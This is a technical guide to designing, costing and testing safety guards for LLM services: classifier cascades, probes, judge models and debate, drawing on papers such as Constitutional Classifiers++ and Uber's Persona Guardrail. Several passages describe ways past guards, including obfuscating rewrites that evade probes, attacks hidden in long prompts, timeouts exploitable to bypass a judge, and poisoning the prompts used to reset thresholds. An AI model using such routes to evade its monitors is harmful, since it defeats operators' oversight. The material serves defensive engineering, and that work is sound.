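Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and hardly changed results on familiar prompts. But a margin wide enough to include confident mistakes would also send most harmless traffic to the second check.

The GPU model scored 0.981 on unfamiliar prompts, but blocking every prompt would score 0.985 because only 100 of them were harmless. The model's accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly blocked about 42 of those 100. The test therefore shows that the CPU classifier misses unfamiliar prompts, but not that the GPU model is a good replacement.

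The cascade, which runs a CPU classifier first and escalates some prompts to a GPU model, doesn't save time, because the CPU classifier takes twice as long as the GPU model. It does save some money. Majhi and colleagues estimate that it costs $3.58 per million unfamiliar prompts, compared with $6.80 for the GPU model alone. But their estimate charges escalated prompts only for the GPU stage, even though the CPU classifier has also run on them. Including both stages raises the cost to about $4.15 ($2.77 for the CPU classifier, plus $6.80 × 20.3% for the escalated prompts), a saving of about three cents per 10,000 requests. This saving assumes that the operator pays nothing for a GPU's idle hours.

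This design is more attractive when the first check is better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes from Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that, like PGuard, reads the main model's internal numbers and adds almost no computation. The application uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends requests with scores in between to a general-purpose judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

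Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to the judge increased the error. This can happen when the probe is right about some prompts that the judge gets wrong, so the more expensive check should not always override the probe. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second check than Flash at every cost.

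Kramár and colleagues set the upper and lower limits separately instead of using the same margin on both sides. An operator who fears wrongful blocks more than misses can therefore require a very high score to block a prompt without the judge, and let prompts with moderately low scores through without it. The researchers' error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so lower error doesn't necessarily mean higher recall.

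The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to judge, a cascade at that cost could escalate at most 2% of prompts, not 8%. The cost figure and the 8% escalation rate may describe different settings, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average. The error bars are also wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the cascade, the probe and Flash is uncertain.

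The choice of probe strongly affects the highest recall the cascade can reach. The simplest probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because it averages its signal over the whole text. The probe that the researchers selected missed 3% of them. But it missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, compared with 21% for Flash. If the probe gives such prompts confidently low scores, the cascade does not send them to Flash.

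### A first check that flags one request in ten

Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons developed from a fixed chain into a cascade. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successors, reports that the earlier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

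They first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt as the main model writes. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair. They then added a model about a third of the size, which reads every exchange and passes only those it flags to the larger one.

This cascade has the recall ceiling described above, so the researchers set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it flags about 10% of all traffic. This would be intolerable if the application refused those requests, but it is acceptable when the application only checks them again. The formula gives a mean cost of 1/3 + 10%, or about 43% of the cost of running the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for 77% of that, as the paper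 reports.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from updating the larger model and the software around it, which cut that model's compute by a factor of three even without the cascade. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures imply.

Cunningham and colleagues measured protection by paying people to look for ways past the guards. They counted an attack as a high-risk discovery if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

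| System | Attempts | High-risk discoveries | Discoveries per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and answer classifier | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small model, then larger exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The researchers conclude that the cascade is as robust as the exchange classifier alone. But there were only two discoveries in one test and five in the other, too few to establish that, and the cascade's test used different questions and a different payment scheme. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked on all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

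In the final version, a probe on the main model's activations replaces the small model as the first stage, and the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This system uses 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier cascade. Eliminating the first stage's compute would reduce the earlier cascade's total by a factor of only about 4, since the second stage accounted for 23% of it. The rest of the reduction must come from other changes, such as escalating fewer prompts or using less compute in the second stage.

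When the researchers ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model. This testing measures how hard it is to find a successful attack, not what share of a fixed set gets through, so it gives no recall figure to compare with those of the other guards. That difficulty is more relevant than recall to an operator who expects determined attackers. But a low flag rate is easier to achieve for this guard, which covers one narrow subject, than for one that covers every kind of harm.

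### Three or five calls for one verdict

The most expensive sequence uses several model calls to debate the same text. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a debate to check whether the main model's answer is safe. The application first retrieves relevant passages from written policies. One call then generates an argument that the answer is dangerous, a second generates a defense of it, and a third, the judge, uses the debate to rate two kinds of threat from 1 to 3. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. One round of debate therefore takes three calls and two rounds take five, not counting the main model's own call.

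The table compares CourtGuard with single-call guards on answers to nine kinds of prompt that three people had labelled. The ordinary judge, the reasoning judge and CourtGuard all use the model gpt-oss-20b here.

| Guard | Calls | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 1 | 67.8% | 22.8% |
| Judge that reasons first | 1 | 78.6% | 21.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1 | 90.1% | 6.9% |
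| WildGuard | 1 | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| CourtGuard, one round | 3 | 95.7% | 10.9% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 5 | 95.7% | 11.5% |

CourtGuard is far better than an ordinary judge on the same model, but its advantage over a trained guard is much smaller. If 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, one round of CourtGuard's debate would catch 96 of them and wrongly block about 1,080 harmless answers. The trained guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, would catch 90 and wrongly block about 680, using a third as many calls. The comparison may slightly favour gpt-oss-safeguard, because its instructions follow the policy people used to label the answers.

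The second round did not improve recall with gpt-oss-20b and slightly raised the false-positive rate. With Llama-3-70B, it raised recall from 82.6% to 87.8% and slightly lowered the false-positive rate, so operators would have to test whether a second round helps their particular model.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the policies rather than the debate. On JailJudge, one of the public test sets, gpt-oss-20b had an accuracy of 81.7% without retrieval or debate. Adding both with a single policy raised it to 84.0%, and adding a second policy to the same two-round debate raised it to 88.7%. The second policy also made a bigger difference than the debate on HarmBench. A single judge with a more complete policy might therefore achieve much of the gain in one call, but Suleymanov and colleagues do not test a single judge with both policies.

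According to the paper, the debate is slower, and smaller models sometimes fail to follow its output format. The calls have to run in turn because the defence replies to the accusation and the judge reads both. Each call also produces an argument or an assessment, while a simple judge may write only one word, so the delay probably grows by a larger factor than the number of calls.

An operator could run the debate only on answers that a single-call guard escalates. If the guard escalated 10% of answers, a one-round debate would bring the mean to 1.3 calls per answer, compared with 3 if every answer were debated. But if the guard were the ordinary judge, and only the answers it flagged went to debate, recall could not exceed the judge's own 67.8%.

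## Choosing and testing a design for a given service

The right design depends on what the operator wants to stop, how long users will wait, and how many wrongful blocks the service can tolerate. An operator can work through the choice in this order:

1. State the harm that the guard should stop.
2. Set the longest acceptable delay and the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
3. Collect a sample of the service's own harmless traffic.
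4. Compare the candidate designs at the same false-positive rate.
5. Run the chosen design without letting it block anything, then switch it on.

The operator sets the limits before comparing guards because someone who already has a favourite will be tempted to pick limits that it meets.

### Stating the harm

"Block any request for a calorie target or a diet plan" is specific enough to test, unlike "block unsafe requests". The operator also has to decide whether a harmless but off-topic request should pass, because the answer affects how to write the policy.

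*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guards on Uber's customer-facing agents. The researchers gave a judge model five versions of a policy and tested each on 2,000 messages to and from four sample assistants, including one for banking and one for travel.

| Policy | Adversarial caught | Off-topic caught | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
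| List of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| List of allowed requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, revised after errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Revised allowed list and forbidden list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

For an assistant with a narrow job, a list of allowed requests works much better than a list of forbidden ones. Adding the forbidden list to the allowed list catches two more adversarial messages in every hundred but more than doubles the wrongful blocks. The researchers revised the allowed list after studying errors on these same messages, but a test on held-out messages showed a similar improvement. A general-purpose chatbot can't use this approach because nobody can list everything people may ask it.

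### Setting the limits

Uber limits a guard's delay to a small, fixed fraction of the whole application's response time, which gives a target of under 100 ms for 90% of guard calls. Pal and colleagues found that models hosted by outside companies could not meet this target consistently, so Uber runs its own judge.

The judge meets the target mainly because each call requires little computation. It outputs a single token, so it spends nearly all its time processing input. About 93% of that input is instructions that are the same in every call, and the server reuses the stored results of processing them. The server also rejects any text over 4,096 tokens before the judge runs. On one accelerator chip, the 90th-percentile latency was 57 to 61 ms at loads of 5 to 50 calls per second, and the 99th percentile exceeded 100 ms at 30 calls per second. These times exclude the network and the rest of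 the application, and each request needs two judge calls, one for the prompt and one for the answer.

In production, 2.1% of traffic exceeds the length cap. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1%, which probably excludes these over-long texts. If the application blocks them and most are harmless, the cap wrongly blocks more texts than the judge does.

The delay limit also affected which model Uber could use. In a comparison of candidates, the deployed model had a median delay of 95 ms and approved 99% to 100% of harmless requests and 15% of a set of adversarial ones. A larger model approved 96% to 99% of the harmless requests and 7% of the adversarial ones, but took 150 ms. The fastest candidate took 81 ms but approved as few as 49% of harmless requests. An operator who could wait another 55 ms might reasonably have chosen the larger model.

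Designers have to specify which requests a delay limit covers. *COGNIT-Guard* cites 50 ms as a typical limit. It chooses its threshold to minimise errors, with an extra penalty for false positives, while keeping the average delay under a limit. In a live test of 130 prompts, its cascade averaged 41.6 ms, but the 95th percentile was 76 ms. The small first classifier handled 123 prompts alone, in about 39 ms each. The other seven took about 89 ms each because they also needed 29 ms to pass the request on and 22 ms for the larger model.

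Sending every prompt straight to the larger model would take about 51 ms on average by the same calculation, slightly over the limit. Few users would wait much longer than that, because the larger model's processing time hardly varies. The cascade suits an operator who cares about the average delay, but the larger model alone is probably better for one who cares about the 95th percentile.

The false-positive limit is easier to set as a daily count than as a rate. On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% false-positive rate blocks nearly 10,000 safe requests daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a blocked user.

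### Sampling harmless traffic

Published false-positive rates can be badly wrong for a particular service. *COGNIT-Guard* wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless legal questions it was built for. The version also trained on more general material had the same rate on those questions but blocked 19.8% of harmless prompts in a general safety test.

General-purpose judges can also wrongly flag harmless documents that contain text addressed to a machine. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests guards that look for hidden instructions in legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.982 on a paired version of AUROC, compared with 0.814 for the best trained guard, but it flagged over 80% of these harmless documents. The more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 did not have this problem, so the study also tests a cascade in which Opus rechecks whatever Haiku flags. An operator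 whose contracts never contain text addressed to a machine could use Haiku alone.

The sample must be large enough to set a threshold. If a guard blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If it blocks 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The operator also has to remove unsafe prompts from the sample. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, 10,000 requests contain about 100 unsafe ones. If the operator treats all 10,000 as harmless and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, the guard may flag little except the most obvious of those 100. The operator only has to read the few hundred highest-scoring requests, because the rest don't affect the threshold.

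The operator needs a second set of prompts to measure recall. It should contain unsafe requests of the kind named in the first step, both plain and adversarial, ideally including some from testers who can retry after a block. Pal and colleagues had language models attack Uber's guard over several turns. The guard blocked over 85% of attacks even when the most capable attacker had the full list of allowed requests, and at least 90% in the other tests. These rates may overstate how well the guard works, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attempts.

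### Which published results can be compared

The table collects results for each design from three studies. Rows with the same source come from the same test. The prompts, models and hardware all differ between sources, so results from different sources cannot be ranked against each other.

| Design | Source | Calls if passed | Relative delay | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
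| Keyword filter | Reddy and Reddy | 1 | 1.0 | 52% | not published |
| Self-critique in a further call | Reddy and Reddy | 2 | 1.2 | 100% | not published |
| Single-call verdict | Reddy and Reddy | 1 | 1.2 | 100% | not published |
| Small classifier (ProtectAI) | Le and colleagues | 1 | 0.03 | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| Judge (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Le and colleagues | 2 | 0.3 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | Le and colleagues | 2 | 1.0 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
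| Judge (GPT-5.1) | Le and colleagues | 2 | 2.7 | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Two judges in parallel | Le and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 | not published | not published |
| Fixed chain | *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* | 3 | 46 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Cascade | *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* | 2 | 0.6 | 58.0% | 0.0% |

The call counts include the main model's answer. Delays are measured against a different baseline in each study. The first three rows use the chatbot without a guard, the next five use the Gemini judge, and the last two use a single short classification call. The cascade's 0.6 also seems to leave out the main model's reply.

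Even detectors run on the same test can't always be ranked. GPT-5.1 caught more unsafe prompts than gpt-oss-safeguard and blocked fewer harmless ones, so it was the better detector on that test. Gemini caught more than GPT-5.1 but blocked ten times as many harmless prompts. To rank those two, an operator would have to adjust their thresholds until both block the same share of harmless prompts, which is hard with judges that return only a few distinct scores. The first three rows have no false-positive rates, so an operator can't tell from them which of those designs is best.

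### A million requests a day

All numbers in the following example are invented. A chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 1% of them (10,000) are unsafe. The operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%.

- The main model shows its first words after 400 ms. It finishes after 3 seconds for 90% of requests and after 6 seconds for the other 10%.
- The keyword filter catches 15% of unsafe prompts, blocks 0.1% of harmless ones and takes no noticeable time.
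- The judge reads the prompt before the main model starts. It takes 500 ms on 90% of calls and 1,500 ms on the rest. At a 1% false-positive rate it catches 90% of unsafe prompts.
- The cascade starts with a small classifier that takes 40 ms. It escalates 90% of unsafe prompts and 9% of harmless ones to the same judge, and the rest pass. The judge now sees few harmless prompts, so the operator can lower its threshold until it catches 95% of the unsafe ones it receives. The whole cascade then blocks 1% of harmless requests.
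- The single-call verdict adds 100 ms to the answer and catches 80% at a 1% false-positive rate. The application shows nothing until it has the verdict.

The delays below are for requests that pass.

| Design | Model calls a day | First words, median | First words, 95th percentile | Unsafe missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 998,000 | 400 ms | 400 ms | 8,500 | 990 |
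| Judge on every request | 1,981,000 | 900 ms | 1,900 ms | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Cascade | 1,080,000 | 440 ms | 940 ms | 1,450 | 9,900 |
| Single-call verdict | 1,000,000 | 3,100 ms | 6,100 ms | 2,000 | 9,900 |

Running the judge model on every request misses the fewest unsafe prompts. But if the operator wants 95% of users to see the first words within a second, only the keyword filter and the cascade are fast enough, and the cascade misses far fewer unsafe prompts than the filter.

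Without that limit, the choice between the judge and the cascade depends mostly on cost. Each day, the judge design uses about 902,000 more judge calls than the cascade and catches 450 more unsafe prompts. At the earlier hypothetical price of $6 per 10,000 short judge calls, the extra calls cost $541 a day, or $1.20 per additional catch, which many operators would pay.

The single-call verdict looks slow because the table measures the time to the first words. If the service shows only complete answers, the single-call verdict is faster than the judge, with a median of 3,100 ms compared with 3,500 ms and a 95th percentile of 6,100 ms compared with 6,500 ms. It also needs half as many calls, but it misses twice as many unsafe prompts.

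The ranking on missed prompts depends heavily on the assumption that the cascade's classifier escalates 90% of unsafe prompts. The cascade misses more than the single-call verdict if the classifier escalates fewer than about 84%, and misses fewer than even the judge on every request if it escalates more than about 95%. If users start sending a kind of prompt that is new to the classifier, and it escalates only 60%, the cascade misses 4,300 unsafe prompts. An operator may not foresee such a drop, because standard test sets can overstate how well a classifier handles prompts from a new source, as Majhi and colleagues point out. The number of calls and the delay would hardly change, so an operator who monitors only cost and speed would not notice the drop.

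Lowering the unsafe share from 1% to 0.1% doesn't change the ranking. The four designs, in the order of the table, then miss 850, 100, 145 and 200 unsafe prompts a day, and block about as many harmless requests as before. But the judge now catches only 45 more unsafe prompts a day than the cascade, so each extra catch costs about $12 instead of $1.20.

### A chatbot, a voice service and an agent

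A public chatbot is closest to the worked case. Its users ask about almost anything, so it can't rely on a list of allowed requests, and it will receive adversarial prompts from people who can try again. But most users will tolerate an extra half second, and a user who is wrongly blocked can rephrase. Either a judge model on every request or a well-tested cascade is suitable.

In a voice service, the caller hears a delay as an awkward silence, and the application can't take back words it has already spoken. This rules out the single-call verdict for all but the shortest answers. A small trained guard that checks the caller's words is more practical. The application could also check each sentence of the answer while the caller listens to the previous one, though this can miss a harmful meaning spread over several sentences.

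Some trained guards are fast enough for this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares five, with median delays of 14 to 72 ms when they handle one request at a time. On one of its robustness tests for prompts, the fastest guard, the developers' own, missed 13% of unsafe prompts and blocked 13% of harmless ones. The slowest missed 21% and blocked 3%. Both would fit within 100 ms at the median, but deciding which is better requires comparing them at the same false-positive rate. A voice operator should run that comparison on transcripts of real calls, since speech recognition introduces errors that typed test prompts don't have.

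For an agent that can act, the number of actions matters more than the number of messages. If a task takes 20 actions and a 500 ms judge checks each one, the checks add 10 seconds. With a false-positive rate of 1% per action and independent errors, 18% of harmless 20-action tasks are wrongly blocked at least once. To keep that below 1% of tasks, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per action.

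*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control a robot or other physical body, therefore divides the time for a whole task with the guard by the time without it. It also measures how many harmless tasks the agent still completes. The paper notes that checking every action beforehand may reduce how often the agent can act, which could itself be dangerous in a moving machine.

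The actions an agent takes before its final answer also need some control, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that Uber's guards do not inspect them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a security agent with this kind of control. Its main model can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program. Ordinary code, not the model, then checks the details and builds the command.

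In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions. One named the wrong kind of target, so the code would have rejected it. In four others, the agent proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a user account. The list limits the damage a wrong choice can do, but the code would have accepted these four because they were on the list and correctly formed. The system was set to wait for a person's approval before acting.

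### Running the guard without blocking

In a shadow run, the new guard checks real traffic and records its verdicts, but the application does not act on them. Any existing guard stays on, so users lose no protection.

Shadow runs are a good way to find repeated false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that watches an agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated boilerplate. On the first day, the boilerplate rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. This false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it before the checker could affect anything. The checker raised no flags over the next 26 days. That is good evidence of few false alarms, but it doesn't measure recall, because a checker that had stopped working would also have raised no flags.

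At Uber, a new policy must first pass tests on three sets of examples: clear cases, adversarial prompts and real traffic. It then goes through a shadow run and a limited period of real blocking before full deployment. The operators compare its verdicts with those of the current policy, but Pal and colleagues warn that a disagreement is not necessarily an error, since either policy may be wrong. A stronger judge labels the examples without access to the guard's verdict. People then review the cases where the judge and the guard disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, in case both are wrong.

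The shadow run also shows how much the guard adds to the main model's own refusals. Because the guard blocks nothing during the run, reviewers can read the main model's answer to each prompt the guard flagged. If the main model refused nearly all of them, the guard will prevent little harm, even if its recall is high. The run should include the busiest hours, when delays are longest.

### Timeouts, reviews and retests

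Tests of guards often leave out timeouts. Suppose 1% of the judge calls in the worked case time out at random. A fail-closed application blocks all 10,000 of those requests, which roughly doubles its wrongful blocks to stop about 90 unsafe prompts that the judge would otherwise have caught. Letting them all through avoids this, but if certain kinds of request cause the timeouts, an attacker may discover that and use them to bypass the judge. A chatbot can fall back on the small classifier as a compromise. An agent that is about to delete a file should fail closed, since a delay does less harm than a wrong deletion.

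The operator should set the time limit from the judge's slowest response times in the shadow run, not the average. The invented judge takes 1,500 ms on one call in ten, so a fail-closed application with a limit of 1,000 ms would block a tenth of all requests.

The operator must also decide who reviews the blocks. The judge in the worked case blocks 18,900 requests a day. Reading them all at a minute each would take 315 hours. Reading a random sample of 400 takes less than seven hours and estimates the judge's precision to within about five percentage points. Reviewers need the authority to change the policy or switch the guard off. According to the timeline in Reddy and Reddy, the eating-disorder charity suspended Tessa only after an activist publicly posted the chatbot's harmful advice.

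A guard that passed its tests can fail after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this for probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, then updated the main model and left the probe unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the worked case, that would mean about 150,000 wrongful blocks a day instead of 9,900. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

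In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the rate back to its target without new labels. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When the researchers put 10 harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset guard caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

These results apply directly only to guards that read the main model's internals. Changing the main model does not affect a separate judge that checks prompts, but the judge's provider may update it, so the operator should pin the judge's version where possible. When the main model changes, answer checks need a retest because they will read different text, and self-critique needs one because a different model will be doing the checking. Operators should also retest after editing the policy or adding a new group of users or a new tool.

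Uber makes it easy to undo a policy change that goes wrong. Pal and colleagues report that each policy in use is a fixed copy. Developers edit a separate draft, which a person must approve before it takes effect, and the previous copy remains available if the new one performs worse.
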